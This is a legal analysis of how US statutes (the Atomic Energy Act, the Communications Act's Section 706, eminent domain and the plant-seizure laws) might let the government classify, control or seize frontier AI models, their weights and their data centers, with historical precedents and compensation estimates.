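The government's argument is strongest for a model trained on secret weapons documents or built specifically to design weapons. It is much weaker for a general model trained on public text, which probably describes every major commercial model. If the weights of such general models counted as Restricted Data, a statute about nuclear energy would give the Energy Department a veto over the AI industry, and a court would want Congress to authorize that more clearly. The Institute for Law & AI ranks the act among the less promising existing powers over AI, in a survey that deliberately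 included long shots. No court seems to have considered the question.

So far the government has relied on cooperation. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the weapons stockpile, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test models for nuclear risks, and the two built a classifier that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Filtering a model's answers addresses most of the danger without requiring anyone to decide the legal status of its weights. It would do little once a developer had published the weights, because users could remove the filter.

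### What secrecy would do to a model

If the energy secretary declared a model's weights to be Restricted Data, the developer would still own them, but ownership would lose most of its value. Only people with the right clearance and a need for access could handle the weights. That would immediately exclude nearly all foreign staff, as well as most American staff until they received clearance. The company's cloud providers would face the same limits. Commercial data centers don't meet the storage rules for nuclear secrets, so the developer would have to withdraw the model from sale.

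A developer whose model weights were classified under the Act would also need an approved place to keep them. Few AI companies have enough chips in buildings approved for such material, so the practical choice might be a national laboratory or a defense contractor's secure site. The government could then gain physical custody of the weights without ordering a transfer, though classification alone would not give it the right to run the model for its own purposes.

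The act provides compensation for revoked patents, recaptured material and the use of a plant, but not for secrecy restrictions alone. A developer that lost its main product to such restrictions would have to argue that the government had effectively taken it, and courts have often rejected such claims when the government only restricts what an owner can do with property.

Publishing the weights would not solve the developer's problem either, because under the rules in eCFR, an unauthorized release does not automatically declassify Restricted Data. The weights could remain classified even while anyone could download them from the internet. People with access to Restricted Data would be forbidden to confirm that the information was classified or accurate, so the experts best able to judge the danger could not discuss it in public.

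### A similar law for AI research

Some proposals would have Congress write a new secrecy law for AI instead of stretching the Atomic Energy Act to cover it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a law that would let certain agencies classify dangerous AI research, even when private laboratories produced it. Publishing such research would carry penalties like those for leaking other secrets. They present this as an example of a policy that might survive in court, but do not argue that it should come first.

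Their argument compares AI chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. Export controls can limit how many chips a rival gets, but a published method that reduces the computing power needed for training lets the rival do more with each chip, and no one can take it back. If a few discoveries could let a terrorist group or a hostile state build a very dangerous system, the government would need to act before they were published.

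The history of nuclear physics offers some support for restricting research. Before the United States had a bomb program, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to hold back papers that might help Germany. One of these papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the graphite paper may therefore have slowed the German program considerably.

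But those physicists were a small group who voluntarily kept a few measurements secret for a few years. Mark and Scher also point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no other group has been widely reported to have one, though they allow that secrecy's role may be indirect. The difficulty of making plutonium and enriched uranium probably explains more of this than secrecy does.

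The scope of a similar law for AI would also be much harder to define. Restricted Data covers three fairly distinct subjects, and even within nuclear policy the Energy Department presumes that mathematics and other basic science are unclassified. AI research has no such boundary, since a better way to train a network on many chips is equally useful for cancer research, advertising and cyberattacks. If dangerous AI research were automatically secret as soon as it was created, a graduate student would be unable to tell whether including a new result in a thesis was a crime. The rule could also stop safety researchers from warning one another about flaws they had found.

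An American secrecy law would slow the spread of discoveries made in the United States, but it could not stop developers in other countries from making and publishing the same ones. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and most of the people who knew how to build them. Chinese companies now publish AI models only months behind the best American ones, along with many of the methods used to build them.

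Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to be the main legal obstacle. A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would need to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It could cite *Progressive*, but the hydrogen bomb design in that case was a much clearer danger than an algorithm that might contribute to a dangerous system years later.

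A narrower law would have a better chance. It could require a senior official to decide each case in writing, limit secrecy to listed techniques with a proven connection to mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, and give the researcher a quick hearing before a judge. Such a law would resemble the Energy Department's current practice with private information more than the act's automatic secrecy. But it would not cover discoveries whose danger nobody recognized in time, which automatic secrecy is meant to cover.

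### The request to pause cryptography research

The government faced a similar problem in autumn 2026, when the NSA asked AI developers to pause their code-breaking research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

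On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that did not mention a pause. The companies said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

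The statement also defended the research itself, citing *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026), an essay that the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had published the day before. She welcomed coordination with security agencies and thought it essential to disclose dangerous findings carefully, so that defenders had time to respond. But she distinguished caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard among cryptographers.

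OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more willing to defer to the government. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide that it controls how such work is done and "who sees what when". The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

None of these accounts cites a law behind the request. Executive Order 13526 does not seem to cover findings the companies made on their own, although the NSA could classify its own analysis of those findings. The Atomic Energy Act does not apply, because the mathematics of ciphers does not involve nuclear energy. The NSA's proposed rules on clearances and early access to findings might bind any company that agreed to them by contract. The government often requires clearances for company staff on sensitive federal projects, but has rarely used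 clearances to restrict theoretical science.

An older model for a voluntary arrangement dates from 1981, when a group of academics and NSA representatives, formed after the 1978 dispute over secrecy orders on encryption, recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The agency could suggest changes but not require them. George Davida, a group member whose own invention had been under one of the 1978 orders, dissented. That system asked researchers to delay or edit papers, but the 2026 request went further and asked companies not to make the discoveries at all.

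The request also has a downside for defenders. Anthropic lost nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, and some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer. If Chinese laboratories are as close in code-breaking as those estimates suggest, they could find the same weaknesses before much of the internet has switched to the newer encryption.

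## Emergency control of communications networks and data centers

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in some emergencies, shut down equipment that carries messages or let a federal agency use it. Congress had radio stations, telegraphs and telephones in mind. The section would give the government control of an AI developer's computers only if a court accepted that a data center or a server is also communications equipment, but it plainly covers the networks that customers use to reach AI models.

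### What each clause allows

The section, which the U.S. Code's *Title 47* prints under the heading "War powers of President", contains three main powers with different triggers.

| Power | Trigger | What the president can do |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | A war in which the United States is engaged | Make carriers put essential defense messages first |
| Radio | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Suspend or amend federal rules, close radio stations and certain other emitting devices, or let an agency use or control them |
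| Wire | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States | Do the same to facilities for wire communication |

An ordinary national emergency activates only the section's radio power, while AI services depend mostly on fiber-optic cable, which falls under the wire power. Descriptions of the section often blur the triggers for these powers. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a legal commentary, presents all the powers as available in "wartime" or a "national emergency". *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, a Federal Emergency Management Agency training page, similarly links priority communications to disasters and other national emergencies.

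The priority power covers only carriers, such as telephone companies, so it would not require an AI developer to answer the Pentagon's queries before other customers'. The clause does not require Congress to have declared the war, and a president might claim that undeclared fighting is enough.

Only the president can issue the proclamations. Once one is issued, a 2012 order by President Obama lets the director of the White House science office exercise most of the powers. The president can suspend or amend rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, television and telephones, but cannot make any change that the FCC could not lawfully make. The section therefore doesn't let a president create a licensing system for AI models by presenting it as a communications rule.

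The wire power ends no later than six months after the war or threat of war ends. The statute also lets Congress end it sooner by a resolution that does not go to the president, but that provision is probably invalid under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision against such arrangements.

If an agency uses or controls a facility, the president determines just compensation and asks Congress for the money. An owner who finds the amount too low receives 75% of it and can sue for more. The section does not provide compensation for an owner whose facility the government merely closes, so that owner would have to bring a claim under the Fifth Amendment.

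A company that willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $5,000, which is negligible for a large developer. An individual who does so can go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

### The telephone takeover of 1918

The federal government has run the country's telephones once, under a different law. A joint resolution of July 16, 1918, let President Woodrow Wilson "take possession and assume control" of any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system for the rest of the First World War. Wilson's proclamation of July 22 put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge of every telephone and telegraph system from midnight on July 31. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) reprints both documents.

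Managers and employees kept working as before, in their companies' names, and the companies could still pay their regular dividends. Under contracts with the owners, the government took the revenue and set the rates. South Dakota sued to keep its limits on local telephone rates. In *Dakota Central Telephone Company et al. v. State of South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court ruled against the state, holding that Congress could authorize the takeover under its war power and that judges could not examine whether conditions justified it or what the president's motives were.

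The justices did, however, interpret the resolution for themselves when they decided who could set rates. A developer fighting a wartime order would therefore fail if it argued that the order was unnecessary, but it could still dispute what Section 706 covers, because the section does not name computers. The telephone companies could not make that argument because the resolution named telephone systems.

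The government returned the telephones at the end of July 1919, more than eight months after the armistice.

### The orders of 1941 and 1942

President Franklin Roosevelt used the radio clause, section 606(c) in the U.S. Code, on December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. His Executive Order 8964, which appears in the Federal Register's *Prescribing Regulations Governing the Use, Control and Closing of Radio Stations* (1941), cited section 606 and gave the president's powers over radio stations to a Defense Communications Board. The order described the powers in the radio clause without giving the clause's letter, but the House committee's report, dated eight days later, identified them as those "now granted in section 606 (c)". The Institute for Law & AI is therefore wrong to write that section 606(c) "has never been utilized".

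The board used them on December 26, when it made the radio stations on all ships within US jurisdiction subject to use, control or closure by the Navy. The Federal Register printed the order on January 1. In March a trade newsletter, the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942), carried a similar order for coastal and marine relay stations. These orders do not show how many stations the Navy took over or closed.

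President Franklin Roosevelt told his press secretary in December 1941 that the government should take over one of the national broadcast networks, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. The networks remained in private hands.

The president had no matching power over wires because the 1918 resolution had expired. The House committee wanted one because the country had several thousand independent telephone companies, and the Army or Navy might need a particular line before anyone could negotiate a contract for it. It said no agency planned to take over communications in general. Congress passed the wire clause in January 1942, and in March the president gave the new powers to the same board through *Executive Order 9089* (Roosevelt 1942). As in 1918, owners and staff were to keep running their facilities as usual unless the board ordered otherwise. President Truman revoked both orders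 in 1947.

Truman invoked the radio clause in December 1951, under the national emergency he had declared during the Korean War. His *Executive Order 10312* (Truman Library) called for plans to silence radio stations or change how they operated, so that enemy aircraft could not navigate by their signals. A narrower claim than the Institute for Law & AI's would be better supported. No president seems to have used the section against a computer, or to have closed or seized anything under it since Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976.

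### Data centers and the wire clause

Suppose the president proclaims a threat of war over Taiwan and puts the Pentagon in charge of a data center where a developer runs its best model. The order would be lawful under section 706 only if the data center were a "facility or station for wire communication".

The government would start with the act's definition of wire communication. It covers the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection, as well as the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission". A customer's question travels to the data center by cable, and the answer returns the same way. The owner of the facilities does not have to be a telephone company. The House committee argued for the wire clause by pointing to thousands of miles of lines owned by companies in other businesses.

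Government lawyers could also cite the emergency-planning rules in the eCFR, which define "telecommunications" to include optical transmission and "telecommunications resources" to include private equipment, facilities and services. But those rules are for planning, and an agency cannot expand a statute's scope by defining a term broadly in its own regulations.

The developer would answer that the definition covers equipment incidental to sending a message, while a data center's main work is computing and it sends messages only as part of that work. If receiving and answering messages by cable were enough, a hospital or a newspaper office would also be a facility for wire communication. The developer could add that the same clause lets the president suspend FCC rules for wire facilities, which suggests that Congress meant the kind of equipment the FCC regulated. The FCC does not license data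 centers, and communications law has for decades distinguished carrying a message from processing information.

The developer has the better argument about the servers and the building as a whole, but it would probably lose over the cables, switches and routers that connect the building to the outside world, because they exist to carry messages. The government could close those connections to cut off the model's customers without seizing any servers, but this would not give an agency the use of the chips. A developer that served the model from several places could move the traffic unless the government closed the connections at all of them. Closing connections at a shared data center would also cut off the cloud company's other customers.

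### Servers and the radio clause

The radio clause would be easier for a president to use because any proclaimed national emergency is enough. It clearly covers a satellite dish or microwave link at a data center, but closing one would have little effect on a data center that also has fiber. An orbital data center that relied on radio to reach the ground would be more exposed.

The government would have to classify ordinary servers as "devices" to bring them under this power. The clause applies to a device that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Servers meet the first condition because their processors leak faint radio noise in that range. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the clause could conceivably cover computers and data centers that run AI systems capable of aiding navigation.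 On that reading, a server might meet the second condition if it runs a model that can plot a ship's course or guide a drone.

That reading ignores the context of the condition. Congress added the language about devices in October 1951, and according to notes in the U.S. Code, the amendment concerned radio facilities an enemy might use for navigation. A bomber crew can steer by a powerful transmitter but not by the radio noise from a server five miles away. If the ability to run navigation software were enough, the president could close or seize nearly every phone and laptop in the country during any national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI itself doubts that courts would apply the clause to AI and thinks the government is unlikely to try.

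The major questions doctrine would make both of these broad readings harder to defend, because a president would be relying on language about telephone lines and enemy bombers to take control of some of the world's most valuable computers. Ball and Frazier expect courts to reject the Communications Act as a basis for compulsory government review of AI models.

Government lawyers would reply that Congress wrote section 706 for emergencies and deliberately gave the president broad powers. Courts struck down Trump's tariffs despite a declared emergency, but they might be more reluctant to stop a president during a real war. The doctrine would also do little to help a developer whose fiber connections the government had closed, because the wire clause expressly allows the president to close such facilities.

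### Control of the machines and access to the weights

If a court accepted that a data center was a wire facility, an agency could have the "use or control" of it and of "its apparatus and equipment". The government would argue that using a computer normally means running the software on it, including a model whose weights are already stored there. It could point out that in 1918 federal control covered the telephone companies' whole business, including their rates. But the 1918 resolution also let Wilson take possession of the systems and "operate" them, and Congress left those words out of section 706.

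The government would have a weaker case for taking a copy of the weights. Weights are information stored on the equipment, and a copy would outlast a power that the wire clause makes temporary. The compensation rules also weaken the case, because they provide for payment to the facility's owners, which could be a cloud company, and do not mention a customer whose files are on the machines. Congress seems to have been thinking about lines and switchboards, not their users' property.

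An early Justice Department opinion, *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States*, concluded that the president could control wireless and cable messages leaving the country in an emergency, even though the Communications Act barred the FCC from censoring radio. It treated the government's use of those messages as evidence as a separate question. This is only a loose analogy for model weights, but it weakens any claim that control of a machine automatically brings a right to everything on it.

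If the developer had encrypted the weights, an agency in charge of a rented data center might find that neither it nor the cloud company had the keys. The agency would then need the developer's help, and the developer could refuse, arguing that section 706 covers equipment but not passwords.

### The "internet kill switch"

Section 706 drew little public attention until Congress began to debate cyberattacks. In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Critics called this an internet kill switch. The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a broader and cruder power, and that their bill would set tighter limits.

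In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access during mass protests, and comparisons to that shutdown hurt the bill. A few weeks later the senators introduced a new version that expressly denied the president authority to shut down the internet. Congress passed neither version, and a cybersecurity bill without those emergency powers failed in the Senate in 2012.

Obama's July 2012 order revived the fears because it assigned officials duties for emergency communications. But it did not change the triggers in section 706, and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy can act only after the president issues any proclamation the section requires.

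The kill-switch reading has some basis in the text, since the internet runs over wires and radio links. A president who proclaimed a threat of war could order the closing of major cables and exchanges. In a national emergency without such a threat, the president could close cell towers and satellite stations, but the section gives no power over the cables. After a serious cyberattack, the president could therefore order a general shutdown only by also proclaiming a state or threat of war.

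In September 2020, Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group introduced the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act to amend section 706 (Gigafact, *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*). Congress did not pass it. A commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, written after Elon Musk's government-efficiency office opened in 2025, still calls section 706 "little used and largely forgotten".

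If a president closed networks to stop one AI model, the order would disrupt much more than that model. An export-control letter like the one of June 2026 would be a narrower method and needs no proclamation. An agency that wants to keep and run a data center for its own purposes would need a power to take property, preferably one that does not depend on a threat of war.

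## Taking property: eminent domain, patent use and plant seizure

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. It could give an agency lasting ownership of a data center, which the communications law does not. But Congress decides which officials may take what property, and the Fifth Amendment alone does not authorize the president to take any.

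A promise to pay therefore does not authorize a taking. In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), the owners of a Washington office building wanted extra rent for a basement the Civil Service Commission had used, although Congress had appropriated a fixed sum for the rent. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that a taking is not an act of the government unless an act of Congress authorizes it, expressly or by necessary implication. In the 1952 steel case, Justice William Douglas reasoned that only Congress can authorize a seizure because only Congress can provide the money for it.

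If an agency seized a developer's property without a statute, the developer would ask a judge to stop it. A judge would usually allow a seizure that Congress had authorized and leave the developer to sue for compensation. The requirement that property be taken for a public use would rarely help the developer. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private development because the plan was supposed to revive the local economy, and military use of a model would much more clearly count as a public use.

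### Land and buildings

The general condemnation statute in the U.S. Code covers only real estate. If another law authorizes an officer to acquire real estate for a public use, the officer can acquire it through a court if the officer believes this is necessary or advantageous to the government. The attorney general must start the case within 30 days of the officer's request. For military projects, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicable statutes in condemnation proceedings* (2011) requires the court papers to cite the acts of Congress that authorized and funded the project.

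Under a quick procedure in the U.S. Code, the government can take title to land before a court settles the price. Title passes when the government files a declaration of taking, which describes the land and the public use, and deposits its estimate of just compensation with the court. The judge can decide when the occupants must leave, and an appeal does not delay the transfer. If the final award is higher than the deposit, the government owes the difference with interest. Before filing, the agency's head must believe that the award will probably stay within any limit Congress has set, because filing commits the government to pay whatever the court decides.

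With the right authorization, an agency could own a data center within days. It would get the land, the building, and the attached power and cooling equipment. The chips are harder to classify as real estate, because operators mount them in racks and replace them every few years. A developer that rents its computing capacity may own neither the building nor the chips. Even if a court treated the chips as part of the building, the model weights stored on them would be very unlikely to count as real estate.

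### Trade secrets and movable property

The Fifth Amendment protects movable and intangible property as well as land. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a program that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. The department fined Marvin and Laura Horne for refusing. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay when it takes a person's car just as it must when it takes a home. The Court found a taking even though the growers had kept a right to any profit from the reserved raisins.

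*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is closer to an AI developer's situation. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to register its pesticides. A federal law let the agency use such data in considering competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, because much of their value lies in the owner's right to exclude others.

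Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended on the rules in force when the company submitted each set of data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so breaking that guarantee would be a taking. Monsanto submitted its later data knowing that the agency could use and disclose it, and the Court held that this was a fair exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

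A model's weights would almost certainly count as a trade secret as long as the developer kept them confidential. An agency that took a copy would probably be taking property, even though the developer kept the original. The developer would lose much more if the agency gave the copy to a rival than if the agency used the model only on its own computers.

*Monsanto* also suggests how Congress might get weights without paying for them. It could require a license to sell a frontier model, make developers hand over their weights to get one, and state in advance what the government may do with them. A developer that applied would arguably have accepted those terms. But in *Horne* Roberts refused to treat permission to sell a crop as a special benefit that the government could grant on such conditions. "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," he wrote. A court would have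 to decide whether a frontier model is more like pesticides or raisins, and the government's own warnings about hacking and biological weapons would support the comparison to pesticides.

### Searching for a statute that covers weights

Congress has occasionally authorized officials to take know-how. An old munitions law in the U.S. Code lets the president condemn "materials, minerals, and processes, patented or otherwise" needed to make nitrates for explosives and fertilizer. Other statutes cover a single industry. For example, *Acquisition of production facilities*, also in the U.S. Code, allows the requisition of plants that produce nuclear material. None of these laws mentions AI models.

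The nearest match is in disaster law, where the U.S. Code's *Detailed functions of administration* lets the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) obtain "materials and facilities for emergency preparedness" by condemnation and take immediate possession of them. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, "materials" include equipment, component parts, and "technical information and processes necessary for emergency preparedness". FEMA can lease real estate under the condemnation power but needs specific authority to take title to it. The power originated in a civil defense act of January 1951, according to the U.S. Code (2014).

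Suppose a developer's unreleased model can find serious flaws in the software that runs water and power plants, and FEMA wants a copy to help utilities fix them. Government lawyers would argue that weights are technical information and that a cyberattack is a "man-caused event", which the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy* pages count as a hazard. Preparing for anticipated hazards expressly includes research and stockpiling necessary materials, and FEMA would not need a declared emergency to do it.

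The developer would answer that Congress was thinking of shelter designs and decontamination methods. It could add that FEMA does not need its own copy if the company is willing to run the model for the utilities. The power also covers only the protection of civilians and the repair of vital facilities, which rules out a copy for military targeting or spying on foreign networks. FEMA would have to pay from its budget. Under the major questions doctrine, a court would be reluctant to read the definitions in a disaster law as authorizing the seizure of such a valuable technology.

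No court seems to have considered this use of the clause, and the developer would probably win. But the words "technical information" fit model weights better than anything in the communications law, and unlike sanctions law, the clause doesn't require a foreign interest in the property.

Shares are harder to take, because no statute seems to let the executive condemn shares in an American company in peacetime. During a war, the Trading with the Enemy Act lets the president take title to foreign-owned property, including shares. The government used it in 1942 to take nearly all the shares in General Aniline & Film, a German-controlled maker of dyes and photographic film in the United States, and held them until 1965. If a developer's shareholders were mostly American, the government could take only a minority stake this way.

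### Using patents and copyrighted works without permission

The government can use a patented invention without asking the owner. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the owner cannot get an injunction and can only sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The rule also protects contractors who use the invention for the government with its authorization or consent. Congress passed the first version in 1910 and extended it to contractors in 1918, after Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, warned that patent suits were making companies reluctant to take war contracts. Another part of the section applies a similar rule to copyrighted works.

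This could matter when developers compete for government work. If Google held a patent on a training method, the Pentagon could authorize OpenAI to use the method to train a military model, and Google's only claim would be for money from the government.

But the section only limits an owner's remedies once the government is using an invention or a copyrighted work. It does not require anyone to hand anything over, and it does not cover trade secrets. Copyright probably covers most of a developer's code but perhaps not its model weights, because US copyright requires a human author and an automatic process sets the weights.

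The section is more useful to an agency that already has a copy of the model. Suppose a developer installs a model on a classified Pentagon network under a contract that forbids certain uses, and the Pentagon ignores the restrictions. The developer could sue over the copyrighted software but could not use copyright to stop the Pentagon from running it. Claims for breach of a federal contract also normally lead only to money damages. To keep control, the developer would have to run the model on its own servers or train the restrictions into the model.

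### The plant-seizure statutes

Three old statutes let the president take over a factory. They mainly give the government temporary possession and leave title with the owner.

| | Selective Service provision (50 U.S.C. 3816) | Industrial mobilization (10 U.S.C. 4882) | Law of 1917 (50 U.S.C. 82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Whenever the president finds that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security | In war, or when war is imminent | In war |
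| Order the company must first refuse | One for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear program | One for necessary products or materials | None, under its broadest clause |
| What the president can possess | Any plant, mine or other facility of the company | A plant that makes arms or necessary military supplies, or could readily do so | Any factory or part of one |
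| Payment | Fair and just compensation as rental | A fair and just rental | Just compensation; an owner who disputes the president's figure gets half of it and can sue for the rest |

The first plant seizure power is in the Selective Service Act of 1948, a military conscription law, and requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. Under the U.S. Code section titled *Utilization of industry*, a company that receives an order must put it ahead of other work and deliver the kind and quality ordered, on time and at the agreed price. If the company refuses or fails to do any of this, the president can seize its facilities. If the two sides can't agree on a price, the company must deliver anyway and accept the amount it is later found to be owed. Willful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

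Orders above $25 million must wait 60 days while Congress is in session, and either house can block them. The Supreme Court's 1983 decision on legislative vetoes probably invalidates that blocking power. It is less clear whether the waiting period would survive without it. A large AI contract could easily exceed $25 million, so this seizure power may be slow to use in a crisis.

The second statute is section 4882 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*. Congress renumbered it from section 2538, effective in January 2022, and much of the writing on the subject may still use the old number. It lets the president act through the head of any department when war is under way or "imminent", a word the section does not define.

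The third dates from March 1917, a month before the United States entered the First World War. Most of its clauses concern orders for ships and war material, but the last lets the president "requisition and take over" any factory, whether or not the government has a contract with the owner. Its definition of "factory" in the U.S. Code includes a building used for "any process". A data center where a model is being trained arguably fits that definition, although its examples are workshops, engine works and shipyards.

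Executive Order 12742, which President George H. W. Bush signed in January 1991, lets the commerce secretary place most orders under these laws but leaves the decision to seize with the president. A developer would therefore probably hear first from the Commerce Department and then, if it refused an order, from the White House.

### Whether an AI developer makes a covered product

The 1948 law covers "articles or materials", and the mobilization law covers "products or materials" and "necessary supplies", but a subscription to a model on the developer's servers looks like a service. The Defense Production Act expressly mentions services, which suggests Congress knew how to include them. A developer could also cite *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), in which the federal appeals court for patent and trade cases held that "articles" in a tariff law meant physical things,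 not digital files. The case concerned a different statute, and one judge dissented, but "articles" probably had a similar ordinary meaning in 1948.

The government would have a stronger case if it ordered a copy of the weights on a drive, for installation on a military network, because it could call the drive an article and the model on it a military supply. The order would still have to meet the other conditions. Under the 1948 law, Congress must have authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear program, and a special military version fits that requirement better than a product on sale to everyone.

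If the developer accepted the order, the president would have no ground for seizure except in wartime, under the 1917 law. A dispute is therefore more likely over an order the developer won't fill, such as one for a model without safeguards against certain military uses. The government would argue that the company had refused to supply the "kind or quality" ordered. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, points out that the government can't cleanly specify what training should produce. The developer could say it had tried but got an unsatisfactory model, and a court would have trouble telling an honest failure from a refusal.

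A lawful seizure would give the government the facility temporarily. The 1948 law lets an agency "operate" the facility to produce what the government requires. The communications law lacks that word, so the government could more easily argue under the 1948 law that it may run the software already on the machines. It would have a much weaker claim to keep a copy of the weights after returning the facility. The law covers a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order, so if the developer rents its machines from Amazon, the government might have to place an order with Amazon first.

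### What happened to seized companies in the 1940s

During the Second World War, the government took over dozens of companies, usually to end a strike or enforce a decision on wages or unions. Often little changed in how the companies ran. When the government seized the coal mines in 1943, mine managers agreed to act as its agents, and the mines put up flags and signs declaring them United States property. The government later argued that it had not taken the mines. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court disagreed and made the government pay for losses caused by a wage increase during its control. An agency could therefore owe compensation even if it posted an official at an AI developer and left the managers in charge.

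Taking possession was harder when the owner resisted. Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company in Chicago, refused to follow the National War Labor Board's orders on its union contract. In April 1944 President Roosevelt had the Commerce Department take over its Chicago operations. The chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out. The government returned the property about two weeks later, but the dispute continued, and in December the Army took over the company's facilities in seven cities.

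The company argued that the seizure law covered producing goods and that it only sold them. A federal judge agreed in January 1945. The appeals court in Chicago reversed him in June, two to one, reading "production" broadly enough to include distribution. The Army returned the property in October, and the Supreme Court set the appeals court's ruling aside because nothing was left to decide. A government lawyer could still use the reasoning to argue that running a model is production, but no court would have to follow it.

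The case also shows how long a seizure can last while its legality is in doubt. The Army stayed for nearly nine months after the first ruling against it. A developer might replace its best model two or three times in that period, so by the time it won in court and recovered its data center, the models there could be outdated.

### What a developer would cost

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the value of the whole company at $1.5 trillion, about a fifth of federal spending in fiscal 2025. The sale raised $81 billion, a record according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). Buying the whole company at the offering price would cost more than eighteen times that amount, and buying OpenAI and Google as well would add greatly to the cost.

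Only Congress can appropriate that money, but the government might owe it before Congress had a chance to vote. The Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation without a dollar limit, pays many court judgments against the United States. If a president seized a company under a statute that authorized the seizure but provided no money, the owners could win a judgment and the Treasury could pay it from the fund. Members of Congress would surely object that the fund was not meant for buying companies.

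Courts value property as of the date of the taking, so the compensation owed depends heavily on when the government acts. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by May, the latter according to the headline of an announcement on the company's site, linked from the closing notice by Anthropic (2026). Seizing the company in February would have cost about a quarter as much as seizing it at the November offering price.

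The prospect of a seizure would change the company's share price. Suppose Congress takes up a bill to buy out Anthropic's shareholders, several senior researchers resign, large customers leave, and the shares fall from $83 to $50, giving the company a market value of about $900 billion. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held that once the government is committed to a project, it can't benefit from a fall in value caused by its own planned taking. If a court applied that rule to the whole fall, the government would pay about $1.5 trillion, the company's market value before the fall.

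In jhallard's scenario, months of public conflict make investors doubt that the company's technology is safe from the government, and the company's value falls before any agency seizes anything. Shareholders would probably bear that loss, because political risk is not a taking. An administration could therefore reduce the compensation it would eventually owe by quarreling with a company first, although evidence that officials had done so deliberately would help the owners in court. Lawyers would also dispute when the government became committed to the taking and how much of the fall in value had other causes.

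If staff leave after the government takes over, the government bears the loss. The share price includes the expected value of their future work, but nobody can sell the government a right to that work. The government could pay the full price and be left a few months later with old models, long-term contracts for computing capacity, and much less research talent than it had paid for.

Taking only part of the business would be cheaper. When the government takes land or a building, courts usually don't make it pay for profits the owner loses because the business has to close or move. But in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army took over an Omaha laundry for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes, and its ordinary customers went elsewhere. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the owners could claim for the lost customers because the government had taken over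 a working business. If an agency occupied a developer's only large data center and ran its models there, the developer would certainly cite *Kimball Laundry* to seek compensation for lost customers.

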